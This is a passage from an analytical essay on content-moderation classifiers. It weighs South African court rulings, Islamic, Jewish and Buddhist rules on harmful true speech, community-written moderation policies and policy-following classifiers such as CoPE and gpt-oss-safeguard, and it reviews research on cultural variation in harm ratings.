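The two approaches also resemble different rules for combining judgments. Lamont counted every group's reasonable reading, so one threatening reading was enough to count against the song, much as FanarGuard uses the harshest judge's rating as its cultural score. The Supreme Court of Appeal considered how a single imaginary listener who knows South African politics would understand the song. Many people who see a clip online know much less. In May 2025 President Trump played footage of the chant to South Africa's president at the White House, as evidence that white farmers were being persecuted.

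Changing a word doesn't solve the problem either. Malema told the 2022 court that the chant had become "Kiss the Boer" under his leadership of the EFF. A simple word filter would allow this version. Lamont had already treated "kiss" as code for "kill", while Malema said it was meant to offend racists who think a Black person should not kiss a white one. A language model with access to both explanations might still be unable to choose between them without further instructions.

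It could report both. The table shows what a system might return for a clip of Malema singing at a party rally if its operator had chosen current South African law as the standard.

| Output | Example |
|---|---|
| Possible readings | A call to shoot Afrikaners, or a demand for land reform |
| Likely audiences | Afrikaners may hear the first, EFF supporters the second |
| Standard applied | The Equality Act as amended in 2021, and the 2024 judgment |
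| Facts that could change the result | A named target, or a recent killing nearby |
| Suggested action | Leave the clip up with a note on the song's history, and ask a local reviewer if either fact applies |

Even this output covers only what to do with the clip. Courts usually treat repairing the harm as a further step. Ntanzi (2025) reports that Sher's ruling covered only the merits of the complaint, with the remedy to follow. In Ackerman's case, Westerdale reports in *Court orders ‘unrepentant’ man to pay R500 000 for using the K-word*, the High Court ordered a public apology, 50 hours of racial sensitisation training and a payment of R500,000. The apology and the training fit ubuntu's ninth feature, helping a wrongdoer see the hurt and change, though a court that orders someone to attend training cannot make them change.

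Because AfriForum failed to prove hate speech in 2022, it could not get a court-ordered apology. In the 2012 mediation, by contrast, Malema and the ANC could acknowledge the hurt without admitting to hate speech. A platform could likewise offer mediation over posts that break no rule. After a complaint, it could send the poster an explanation of why the words hurt, let the poster reply or apologise, and offer both sides a conversation with a trained mediator.

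This would have to be voluntary, since a person who has just received a threat may have good reason to refuse to meet its author. It would also be too expensive for most posts. But a few disputes come back for years, and a platform could afford mediators for those. The 2022 trial alone took ten days in court.

Malema, the EFF leader, has since gone some way towards reassuring the people the song offends. *‘We never called for literal killing’* (Goni, 2026) reports that he told a rally on 31 October 2026 that the chant was never a literal call to kill and that the killing of farmers, white or Black, must stop. Local elections were days away, and the statement was not an apology. An operator could still attach it to older clips of the song, where it might reassure a worried viewer more than either court's label would.

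## The case for religious law and teaching on speech

Ubuntu gave South African judges little guidance on which words are wrong. Islamic, Jewish and Buddhist texts are far more specific, and they treat some true statements as wrong. Safety policies are often more lenient toward true statements. Llama Guard 3's defamation category, for example, covers only verifiably false statements.

Suppose someone posts an entirely true warning in a neighbourhood group: "Don't buy a phone from Victor Hale. He sold me a used one as new and won't refund me." Most safety classifiers would probably pass it. A scholar in any of the three traditions would want to know more about its writer and its readers.

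### Backbiting in Islamic law

Muslim jurists sort acts into five grades: obligatory, recommended, permitted, disliked and forbidden. Disliked acts are better avoided but are not sins. The same sentence can belong to different grades in different circumstances.

Islamic law normally forbids backbiting. *Revival of Religious Learnings*, by the theologian Ghazzali (d. 1111), defines it as saying something true about an absent person that they would dislike. A false statement is slander. Ghazzali counts writing as well as speech, and a listener who doesn't object shares the blame. Hale could therefore complain of backbiting even though he did cheat.

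The 13th-century jurist an-Nawawee listed six exceptions to the ban on backbiting, which appear in English in *What Type of Backbiting is Permissible?* (An-Nawawee, 2013). People may complain to someone who can put an injustice right, seek help in stopping a wrong, ask a scholar for a ruling, warn others, discuss sins committed openly, and identify someone by a well-known nickname such as "the blind guy". Using the same nickname to degrade him is forbidden, so whether it counts as an insult depends on the speaker's purpose.

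The fourth exception covers the post about the phone. The Prophet told a woman with two suitors that one was penniless and the other beat his wives. An-Nawawee even makes some warnings a duty. Anyone who knows that goods are defective, or that the seller is a thief, must tell a buyer who doesn't know. But if "don't do business with him" would be enough, it is wrong to mention his other faults. The speaker must also intend to give advice, and an-Nawawee warns that someone moved by jealousy may believe he is doing so. Even a true post could therefore be a sin if its author runs a rival phone stall.

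A post also reaches many people who will never buy a phone from Hale. The Qur'an disapproves of bad speech in public "except on the part of one who is being wronged" (4:148 in most editions, Al Hakam's translation). This exception seems to cover the cheated customer, but a neighbour who merely shares the post would have to rely on the duty to warn.

Mohammad Hashim Kamali, an Afghan-born legal scholar who taught in Malaysia, derives a right to free speech from Islamic duties such as giving sincere advice, promoting good and preventing evil. In *Freedom of Expression in Islam* (1996), he separates moral restraints on speech, such as the rule against backbiting, from legal ones, such as those against slander, insult, sedition and blasphemy. The Qur'an sets a punishment of 80 lashes for *qadhf*, a form of slander in which someone alleges illicit sex without the required witnesses, but no court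 has a comparable penalty for ordinary gossip.

The five grades also include a category that content-safety classifiers lack, since these can label a post harmful or acceptable but not obligatory. Wrongly removing small talk does little harm, but when a classifier removes a warning that someone had a duty to give, the next buyer loses money. A standard accuracy score counts both false positives equally.

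### The Chofetz Chaim's seven conditions

Jewish law calls damaging true speech *lashon hara*. Its best-known code is *Sefer Chofetz Chaim* (1873) by Rabbi Yisrael Meir Kagan, usually called the Chofetz Chaim after his book. Kagan forbids demeaning speech about a friend "even if it be absolute truth" and even if it causes no visible damage (translation from Scribe Quarterly's *On One Foot*, 2025).

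Kagan does allow such speech for a constructive purpose (*to'elet*), on seven conditions. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *When Is It Permitted to Share Negative Information?*, a lesson from an Israeli religious college, sets them out. Applied to the phone, they would look roughly like this:

1. The speaker saw the wrong or has verified it. The customer was there.
2. It really is a wrong in Jewish law. Selling a used phone as new almost certainly is.
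3. The speaker has first rebuked the wrongdoer in private. Asking for a refund may or may not count.
4. The account is accurate. "He cheats everyone" would fail.
5. The speaker wants to protect people and not to enjoy hurting Hale.
6. Nothing else would achieve the same end. A word with the market's manager might.
7. The consequences for Hale are no worse than Jewish law would impose. A rabbinical court might order a refund, whereas a popular post could close his business.

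The last condition is the hardest to meet online, because the customer cannot know how far the post will spread. Kagan's cases are more private. The Chofetz Chaim Heritage Foundation's *Rechilus L'To'eles* introduces them with a couple about to hire a builder. A friend had paid the same builder in full when the work was 80% done, and the builder then disappeared for six months. The friend knows who needs the warning and what they are about to sign.

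According to the scholar Benjamin Brown, whom Yeshivat Har Etzion quotes, Kagan also allows public exposure only of people who cheat habitually. Selling one bad phone might not make Hale a habitual cheat. On this reading, the customer could still warn a friend who was about to buy from Hale, but should hesitate to tell the whole neighbourhood.

### Two discourses of the Buddha

The *Vaca Sutta* gives five conditions for well-spoken words: the speaker says them at the right time, truthfully, affectionately, beneficially and "with a mind of good-will" (Access to Insight's *Vaca Sutta*).

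A longer discourse, *To Prince Abhaya*, concerns speech that hurts. A rival teacher sends the prince to ask whether the Buddha would ever say something disagreeable. If the Buddha says yes, he is no better than ordinary people, and if he says no, he must explain why he told his cousin Devadatta that he was bound for hell. The Buddha replies that the question has no simple yes-or-no answer, and asks what the prince would do if the baby on his lap had a stick in its mouth. The prince says he would take it out, even if that drew blood, because he has sympathy for the child.

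The Buddha then sorts words by whether they are true, beneficial and agreeable to others. He says only what is both true and beneficial, and he chooses the right time to say it, whether or not it is agreeable. Tan notes in *Abhaya Rājakumāra Sutta* that these three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations, of which the discourse mentions six. The two it omits are both false but beneficial. The text therefore would not support a customer who invented a second victim to make the warning more convincing.

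The post about Hale is true, useful and disagreeable to him, so whether it is acceptable depends mostly on timing and goodwill. The goodwill presumably has to extend to Hale, so a furious customer could save ten buyers from a bad phone and still fail this condition. Speaking "affectionately" looks even harder, though the word may concern the manner and not the message, since the stick has to come out of the child's mouth either way. An-Nawawee makes the warning a duty, but neither discourse does.

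### What a classifier can observe

All three traditions consider truth, intention, benefit and timing, but they use them differently.

| | Islamic law | Chofetz Chaim | The two discourses | What a classifier can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Makes the remark backbiting instead of slander | Necessary, and the speaker must have checked | Necessary | Whether the writer claims to have been there |
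| Intention | Must be to advise | Must be to protect | Must be goodwill | Tone, which is weak evidence |
| Benefit | Can make speaking a duty | Excuses speech if no better way exists | Necessary | Whether there is a practical warning |
| Timing | Before the sale, for a warning to a buyer | After a private rebuke | A condition of its own | The date, and any question the post answers |

A classifier could do better on the smaller rules. Kagan requires people to say when their information is second-hand, according to the Chofetz Chaim Heritage Foundation's *The Seven Rules of Toeles*. A language model can easily tell "he cheated me" from "I heard he cheats people". It can also spot details that no buyer needs, such as Hale's weight or his divorce.

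The rest of the conversation would also help. The Chofetz Chaim Heritage Foundation's *Constructive Purpose* describes how Kagan lets people ask about a possible business partner if they explain why they want to know. If someone in the group had written, "I'm about to buy a phone from Victor Hale, is he honest?", the same post would be a timely answer to someone who needed it. A marketplace could go further and show the warning only to people looking at Hale's listings. That would protect buyers with less damage to his reputation, and it would not require a program to guess anyone's motives.

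### Existing work

Nobody seems to have built a content-safety classifier based on any of these bodies of rules. The closest is FanarGuard, for which Fatehkia and colleagues had models grade, among other things, how offensive an answer was to Arab culture and Islamic values. A grade for offensiveness would be little help in deciding whether a true warning about a trader gives too much detail.

*God says we are right!* (2026), a study of religion and propaganda on Arabic social media, recommends that platforms work with religious scholars on standards for moderating religious texts. This covers how people use scripture online, which is a narrower subject than how they talk about one another. A thesis, *Hate Speech from the Traditional Islamic Perspective*, sets out to define hate speech from the Qur'an, the Prophet's example and juristic reasoning. An operator could give such a definition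 to a classifier that reads a written policy, but the thesis doesn't build such a classifier.

### Reasons to use these rules

The best reason to apply religious rules on speech is that many users already accept them. A devout Muslim has usually heard since childhood that backbiting is like eating a dead brother's flesh. People also still ask for rulings. *Irsyad al-Hadith Series 346*, from the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia, answers a question about permissible backbiting by citing the six cases in which an-Nawawee allowed it. A user who disputes a classifier's decision under these rules could ask a scholar they trust, an option most company policies don't offer.

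The rules also give detail that company policies tend to lack. An-Nawawee, for example, has separate advice for someone consulting a scholar about a bad husband. That person may name him but would do better to ask about "a man who has done such and such". An annotator could apply that distinction without much training.

The age of religious rules on speech is weaker evidence of their value. Centuries of use have exposed many hard cases, but mostly in communities where people knew one another and gossip spread in person. The strict Jewish version of these rules is also fairly recent. Brown's *From principles to rules and from Musar to Halakhah* (2008) describes Kagan's rulings as part of a move from ethics to law. People may also keep an old rule because their parents did, whether or not it reduces harm.

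### Guiding a speaker and deleting a post

In *Guarding the Tongue*, An-Nawawee advises people to stay silent if they doubt that their words will do any good. This advice is meant for people judging their own speech, who usually lose little by following it. A platform that applied the same threshold to its users' posts would delete every post of doubtful benefit and have very few left.

Much of the religious material guides people's own speech and how they respond to the speech of others. The Buddha described to a prince what he himself would say, and gave nobody the power to silence anyone else. The "Simile of the Saw" pairs the five good qualities of speech listed in Wisdom Library's *Philosophy of language in the Five Nikayas* with their opposites, and teaches monks to keep their goodwill when others speak to them harshly or falsely. Ghazzali's remedy for backbiting is to repent and ask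 the injured person's pardon. He also tells how the early Muslim sage Hasan of Basra sent dried grapes to a man who had backbitten him, in return for the good deeds that backbiters were thought to lose to their victims.

Islamic law authorises some suppression of speech. Kamali accepts legal penalties for insult and allows the destruction of books that spread "pernicious views and doctrines". But these powers belong to courts and public authorities. Giving them to a company requires a further argument, which the rules on backbiting don't provide.

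The rules better support tools that people apply to themselves. Ghazzali says that someone who hears backbiting should object, change the subject or leave, so a user might reasonably turn on a filter that hides gossip from their own feed. Hale's customer could still post, and everyone else could still read the warning. The rules also suit a chatbot that someone asks to write the post, because it is helping to compose speech rather than judging someone else's. It could ask whether the customer has spoken to Hale, and leave the divorce out of the post.

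### Disagreement among authorities

An-Nawawee reports that scholars agree on his six exceptions. Jewish authorities are more divided about Kagan's conditions. The *Pitchei Teshuva*, a 19th-century commentary, calls a well-meant warning a great deed, while Kagan treats it as an exception to a prohibition. Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Kook compared such a warning to returning lost property, so even a risk to someone's money can create a duty to speak.

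The difference matters if the customer suspects that Hale's phones are stolen but isn't sure. Kagan would let the customer pass on the suspicion only if the listener will take precautions without believing it. Otherwise he protects Hale, borrowing a Talmudic argument against killing one person to save another: who says your blood is redder than his? Rabbi Shlomo Rosner replies that the argument fails if the victim stands to lose far more than the suspect.

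Rabbis also disagree about whether someone who hates the trader may give a useful warning about him. Kagan says the speaker must force himself to have pure motives. Queens Jewish Link's *Purposeful and Hateful at the Same Time* concludes that the warning is permissible if it will definitely prevent harm, and notes that some authorities do not require protection to be the main motive. Levin is more lenient in *What Are The Seven Conditions That Have to be Met to Speak*. He reduces the seven conditions to four and says that people acting in good faith will almost always meet them.

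A classifier "based on Jewish law" would therefore have to follow a particular authority or report more than one answer. The #MeToo movement would be a hard case. Yeshivat Har Etzion points out that the movement often publicises accusations without verifying them or rebuking the accused privately, so it probably falls outside Kagan's exception, though a view like Kook's is more permissive.

### Blasphemy and people outside the faith

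The argument from acceptance fails for people who never accepted the religion. An atheist with ordinary decency already does most of what a rule against backbiting requires, but a rule against blasphemy would require them to treat as sacred something they think is false.

Islamic authorities apply this rule to non-believers too. Kamali treats blasphemy as an offence that a judge may punish at discretion. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Freedom of Speech* (2009), a resolution by jurists from many Muslim countries, protects free expression but excludes "aggression against religion", and calls for international legislation against attacks on faiths. The traditional Jewish list of laws for non-Jews also forbids blasphemy. In the *Brahmajāla Sutta*, by contrast, the Buddha tells his monks not to be angry if outsiders disparage him, but to explain what is untrue. Even so, a court in mostly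 Buddhist Myanmar jailed a bar manager from New Zealand in 2015 over an advertisement that showed the Buddha in headphones.

Some Muslim scholars worry about how governments use such limits. In a 1993 article, also called *Freedom of Expression in Islam*, Kamali argues that modern interpretations of sedition restrict speech far more than Islamic law, which allows only the restrictions needed to counter an imminent danger to public order. A state that asks a platform for an "Islamic" classifier may want it to enforce the broader modern restrictions.

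An operator could adopt the rules on backbiting and leave out those on blasphemy. Some believers would object that an outsider had kept only the convenient parts of their law. But a mosque or synagogue that runs its own forum could choose the rules itself, and people who join would know what they were agreeing to. Members who later doubted the faith would still need some protection. On a platform open to everyone, a believer's wish not to see a cartoon of a prophet is a good reason to offer a filter but a poor reason to delete the cartoon from an atheist's page.

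## The case for rules written by the affected community

People who share a space have to live with its rules, and they usually know its jokes and feuds better than a company does. A mosque that runs its own forum can justify its rules by religious law, but also by the fact that its members are the people who use the forum. A chess club or a support group for cancer patients could make the second argument too.

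Another reason for the people injured by speech to write the rules is that they notice harms others overlook. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) reports a complaint from Tamil users that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because their American policies did not mention caste. People who had experienced such harassment would have been unlikely to omit caste from the rules.

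But the people who share a space are often not the people harmed by what is said there. The Chakma, the largest Indigenous people in Bangladesh, are a small minority on Bangladeshi Facebook, so they could easily lose if all its users voted on the rules. But if Chakmas wrote the rules alone, millions of Bengalis would have to follow rules they had no say in.

### Global and local rules in four regions

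Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. They interviewed users, moderators and company staff, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. About 41% of them said a platform had removed or restricted their content, ranging from 22% of the Swahili group to 58% of the Tamil group. People who have lost posts may be more willing to answer such a survey, so the rate among all users is probably lower.

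Meta, X and YouTube mostly apply one policy worldwide. Company staff said this treats users equally and gives governments less chance to interfere, though Elswah and colleagues leave open whether it prevents such interference. Moderators found a single set of rules easier to learn. But Quechua moderators had to use a policy translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, with examples of offensive speech that were irrelevant in Quechua. They had little power to change it, even when they were the company's experts on the language.

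TikTok adjusts some of its rules by region. Its moderators would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country, but leave it up if it came from Tunisia. Kenyans could post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, while Tanzanians could not. Moderators often forgot which rules applied where. The regional rules, though meant to respect local culture, also restrict people who disagree with its norms. For example, moderators would remove the short-sleeves video even if a woman in the Gulf had posted it to challenge a dress code.

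JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to content from their own country and relies little on automation. Its three million users seemed largely satisfied, but the method may not work on a much larger platform.

None of this directly tests rules that communities write. A company can have local rules without giving local people a say, as when TikTok decided how much of a woman's arms Gulf users may see. Reddit, which Elswah and colleagues group with TikTok, comes closer to community-written rules because volunteers write many of the rules for their own forums.

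### 132 examples from Hindus and Chakmas

In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked members of two Bangladeshi minorities what hurt them and why, looking for remarks that dismiss or misrepresent a minority without being openly hateful. They started from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice, in which people struggle to make sense of their own experience because the shared concepts come from more powerful groups. For example, a Chakma user who wants to report a remark may find that no category on the form fits it.

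For a month in late 2024, 11 Hindus in a private Facebook group and 11 Chakmas in a private WhatsApp group shared posts that had offended them. The researchers especially wanted posts that the majority or the platforms had dismissed as harmless. Participants explained each choice by citing scripture, resolutions on Indigenous rights or their own lives. The two groups produced 53 examples about Hindus and 79 about Chakmas.

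Mod-Guide uses this collection to advise people on what they have written:

1. Software splits the examples and explanations into short pieces and stores a numerical representation of each piece's meaning.
2. When someone enters a text, the software retrieves the two stored pieces that are closest to it in meaning.
3. GPT-4 reads those pieces together with the text and an instruction to play one of five roles. A teacher explains the problem and suggests alternatives, a mediator sets out different perspectives, and a judge rules on whether to keep the text. A representative considers Bangladesh's broader values, and a protector looks out for minorities.
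4. GPT-4 writes brief feedback in Bengali.

The community can add or withdraw an explanation without retraining anything, and a critic can check which explanation influenced an answer.

One example concerned the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where most of the Chakma participants lived. The army has been there for decades, and Indigenous people have lost land and suffered violence. A user from the Bengali majority told people who wanted the army out of the hills, "you don't even know that you don't know much!" GPT-4 alone did not flag the comment as hateful, hurtful or insensitive. With the community's explanations, it labeled the comment dismissive and suggested inviting people to discuss the matter together. An expert on Indigenous rights considered the second answer more accurate.

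GPT-4's answer is probably reasonable as advice to the writer, but it would be a poor reason to delete the comment, a rude opinion on a political question that human rights law would almost certainly protect. The suggested rewording also drops the writer's opinion. The part of the answer that Das and colleagues quote does not mention land or violence, so a Bengali reader might learn only that the comment was impolite. Mod-Guide could show such readers what the Chakma participant wrote, which would probably teach them more than GPT-4's summary.

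Another answer was worse. A Muslim user had mocked people who guarded Hindu temples and had offered to help anyone who wanted to break the idols. Acting as mediator, Mod-Guide objected to the disrespect for idol worship and recommended mutual respect, but it did not mention the offer to break idols, which was surely the most important part in a country where mobs have attacked Hindus.

### What two experts and 15 users can show

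Two experts, one for each minority, reviewed GPT-4's answers to ten randomly chosen posts, written with and without the community's explanations. The Hindu expert found most of the answers written without them somewhat correct but shallow. For example, when a post said Hindus should not worship idols, only the answer written with the explanations discussed what idols mean to worshippers. In another post, GPT-4 missed a vulgar word aimed at Indigenous women, both with and without the explanations.

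The test was easier than real use would be. Das and colleagues tested the software on posts from the same collection it searched, so it could often find the post it was classifying, with an explanation attached. The results suggest that GPT-4 can use a community's reasons when it is given them, but not that it can recognise a new insult. The collection also contained no harmless posts, so the test could not measure false positives.

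In a separate study, 15 people from majority and minority groups read answers in all five roles and chose the most useful. Their choices varied by ethnicity (p = 0.0104). If ethnicity made no difference, a pattern at least this strong would turn up by chance about 1% of the time. Their choices did not vary detectably by religion (p = 0.596).

That calculation is unreliable with so few people. If each person made one choice, 15 choices spread over five roles and two ethnic groups would average 1.5 per combination, while a common rule of thumb for this test is at least five. If each person judged several texts, the counts would be higher, but one person's choices are not independent. The paper also does not report which role each group preferred, so a designer could not act on the result. A sample of 15 could also easily miss a large difference between religious groups.

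Das and colleagues argue that dismissing small datasets from minorities would exclude those minorities again. The argument holds for the 132 examples, since a single explanation can reveal a harm that is missing from a million American labels. But a small dataset is still not enough to support a statistical claim about what Bengalis and Indigenous people prefer.

The community's control was also limited. The eight researchers, none of whom is Chakma, wrote the instructions for the five roles. Chakma participants supplied examples and reasons, but GPT-4 generated the conclusions from them. A community has to write the policy itself to decide what follows from its examples and reasons.

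### How CoPE learns to follow a policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier has no access to the policy and has to infer the rules from labelled examples. A policy-reading classifier takes the policy as input, but it could still give the text little weight and rely on the ideas of harm it learned in training.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, tried to prevent this by training a small model on data in which the same post appears with several policies and its correct label changes from one policy to the next. One hate speech policy might forbid subtle slights against many groups, while another forbids only threats against a few. A model that has only learned what hate speech usually looks like will get some of these labels wrong, so it has to use the policy's text.

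Every policy consists of a definition, a list of what to flag, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples. To find unclear passages, the team had one language model reword each policy and a second model label the same posts under both wordings. People checked the posts whose labels differed and revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed closely, with an F1 score above 0.9. The team then wrote stricter, looser and slightly altered versions, so one policy could become 15 to 25.

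This procedure shows that a model treats two wordings the same way, which is weaker than showing that people do. The team also avoided rules about a speaker's intentions or the truth of a claim, so CoPE would be a poor choice for enforcing the religious rules on backbiting.

CoPE matched or beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on all six test sets in the paper, on posts and policies CoPE had not seen in training. Its F1 scores ranged from 73 for harassment to 91 for hate speech. The biggest gap was on harassment, where GPT-4o scored only 30 because it missed most of the harassing posts.

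Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, which describes a successor the company released in May 2026, gives a newer comparison, with scores averaged over seven kinds of harm.

| Classifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| CoPE-B, text version | 81 |
| CoPE, original version | 80 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 |
| Gemma 4, the model underlying CoPE-B | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 75 |
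| ShieldGemma | 58 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 52 |

The last two have fixed categories, so, as expected, they do badly with other people's rules. The differences among the rest are modest, and special training added about five points to Gemma 4. Zentropi also created the test policies and labels, and its models may have benefited from training on policies by the same writers. CoPE-B's lead over GPT-5.4 comes largely from toxic speech, which Zentropi defines unusually narrowly, and from violence. GPT-5.4 was ahead on hate speech, 91 to 87.

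OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, writes out its reasoning before labeling a text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6%, and the far bigger gpt-5-thinking 43.2%. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that reasoning about every post is slow and expensive.

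### One clause about the army

Suppose a Chakma discussion group wanted to stop remarks like the one about the army. A short policy in CoPE's format might look like this, though real members might write something quite different:

- **Definition:** Remarks that belittle people for wanting the army to leave the Chittagong Hill Tracts.
- **Flag** a post that calls such people (a) ignorant, (b) liars or (c) traitors.
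- **Do not flag** a post that (d) argues for or against the army's presence without doing any of these, or (e) repeats such a remark to report or criticise it.

Some members might propose deleting clause (a) because they think adults can cope with being called ignorant. The table shows what a classifier should do before and after the change.

| Post | With clause (a) | Without clause (a) |
|---|---|---|
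| "People who want the army out don't know anything." | Flag | Pass |
| "People who want the army out are traitors." | Flag | Flag |
| "The army should stay, because it keeps the peace." | Pass | Pass |
| "My boss says we're ignorant for wanting the army out. How should I answer?" | Pass | Pass |

Only the first label changes. The written policy also gives members something definite to argue about. A Bengali member could point out that it does not protect people who want the army to stay.

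A government could just as easily give the same model a policy against criticism of the army. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest licences that forbid mass surveillance. But the licence for CoPE-B permits broad use, and Zentropi only discourages surveillance.

### Whether the model follows the rules it reads

GPT-4 did not flag the army comment until it was given the Chakma explanations. A classifier that judged posts the same way might pass the first post in the table whatever the policy said, so it would be right only by luck when the policy lacked clause (a). The group could detect this only by testing the classifier with and without the clause. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test for image classifiers, uses this method and gives credit only if the model is right under both policies.

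Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a similar experiment on text. They took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule, and checked whether each model changed its verdict to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard, a model trained specifically to apply supplied rules, changed its verdict in only 36%. Its accuracy also fell from about 82% to 74% when the researchers shuffled the rules, which should make no difference.

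These results are a serious warning, but they come from small models, and Li and colleagues were promoting a rival system. They did not test CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard. CoPE's training addresses this fault, and Zentropi has promised a separate test of how well CoPE-B applies different policies to the same content.

Long policies cause further problems. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify which rules each conversation broke. The policies averaged 16 rules at the easiest level and about 29 at the level that added exceptions and conditions. The hardest level restated everything in terms of invented concepts. The table shows how often a model named exactly the right set of broken rules.

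| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (larger), whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (larger), one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This scoring is harsh, because a typical conversation broke five to seven rules and one mistake made the whole answer count as wrong. A group with five clauses and a yes-or-no question has a much easier task, and newer models will probably do better. If the group uses gpt-oss-safeguard, it should still check one rule at a time, together with that rule's exceptions. The low scores for invented concepts are more worrying for a community whose ideas of harm rarely appear in training data, though real traditions are less foreign to a model than invented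 ones.

Reading the model's reasoning does not fully solve the problem, because OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material that does not reflect the policy it was given. How well these models work in a community's own language is also uncertain. Zentropi has optimised CoPE-B for American English. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, including Bengali and Swahili but not Chakma, Tamil or Quechua, and only as a chatbot answering exam questions.

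Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a written prompt will never fully control even better models. They are probably right, but a rulebook doesn't fully control human moderators either. TikTok's moderators, for example, sometimes forget the rules. A community can reasonably use an imperfect classifier if it tests how the classifier applies the clauses it cares about and lets people appeal decisions to a community member.

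### The work of writing rules

Twenty-two people spent a month collecting examples for Mod-Guide, and others joined the groups but never posted. The work also required people to revisit remarks that had hurt them. Turning such examples into a policy takes further rounds of drafting and testing, and may take more if members disagree.

ROOST, a non-profit that shares open safety tools, notes that smaller platforms in particular often have no well-tested policies to start from. It hosts free "policy packs" for them to copy, including one on terrorist content from the Christchurch Call Foundation. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced another set for gpt-oss-safeguard. A pack saves work, but parents in Dhaka may not share OpenAI's idea of what suits a teenager. A pack is still better than a fixed list of harms, because a group can delete the clauses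 it dislikes.

Software can also help with the drafting. Zentropi offers a tool that adjusts a policy to fit posts a group has already labelled. Members could label a few dozen posts, discuss the ones they disagree about, and then edit the draft. They would have to check the draft for norms that the software added.

Running the classifier is a smaller obstacle. CoPE-B needs an expensive graphics processor, but the original CoPE can run on a much cheaper one. Zentropi also runs CoPE-B as an online service with a free tier, but a group that discusses the army may not want to send its posts to a company in San Francisco.

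Large communities will find this easiest. Entries on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker of the organisation behind Wikipedia, show engineers adding CoPE-B to an experimental service called "policy-violation". Wikipedia's volunteers have spent 25 years writing and arguing over their rules, and they have engineers to help them. A Chakma group with a few hundred members has neither advantage. Platforms already pay contractors to apply company rules in languages such as Quechua, and they could pay some of the same people to help their communities write better rules.

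## How much judgments of harm differ across cultures

Whether a classifier takes its standard from a treaty, a mosque or a Chakma discussion group matters mainly if people judge speech differently. People agree on a good deal. In one survey, more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours were in each of ten situations. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports that the societies ranked these combinations similarly. The remaining differences are harder to measure, especially for harmful speech, because few builders of safety datasets record where their raters come from.

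### Eight datasets out of 1,062 records

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reports a search for safety datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and their country of birth, residence or nationality. Only eight of 1,062 candidate records qualified.

They then placed each rater in a cultural zone on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses data from the World Values Survey. One axis of the map runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. The zones group countries by values and history more than by location, so the Philippines is in the "Latin America" zone.

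Some raters are strict about everything, and some items look bad to almost everyone. A multilevel model separates these tendencies from the effect of culture. In simplified form, the model is

Hᵢⱼ = β₀ + Cᵢ + Dᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Hᵢⱼ is the harm rating that rater i gives item j, and β₀ is a baseline. Cᵢ is the effect of the rater's cultural zone, and Dᵢ is the effect of age, gender and, where known, ethnicity. uᵢ is how much stricter or more lenient the rater is than those facts predict, vⱼ is how much worse the item looks to raters in general, and εᵢⱼ is the remainder. For yes-or-no ratings, the model predicts the odds of a "yes" instead.

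Saakyan and colleagues fitted the model with and without the cultural zone, Cᵢ. Adding it significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, so culture helped predict ratings even after accounting for demographics. The last column shows how much of the variance between raters disappeared when they added Cᵢ.

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Cut in variance between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
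| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-made images | 379 | 18.5% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 6.5% |
| D3 | Offensive comments | 4,309 | 4.8% |
| Severity | Kinds of harmful content | 1,416 | 3.2% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 2.1% (not significant) |
| CREHate | Hateful posts | 1,039 | 1.1% |
| PRISM | The rater's own chat with a model | 1,303 | 1.1% |
| DIVE | AI-made images | 636 | None |

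The average cut is small, at 4.64%, and would be about 2.7% without the CulturalFrames dataset. CulturalFrames is also the hardest dataset to interpret, because raters from each culture saw a different set of images, so some of the apparent difference between cultures may come from the images.

Even these percentages can mislead, because they cover only the variance between raters. Ratings also vary with the item and with how a particular person reacts to it. In D3, cultural zone explains only about 1% of all the variation in ratings.

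On their own, age, gender and ethnicity reduced the variance between raters by an average of 5.25%, and cultural zone on its own reduced it by 5.08%. A company that balances its raters by age and gender therefore has about as good a reason to balance them by culture.

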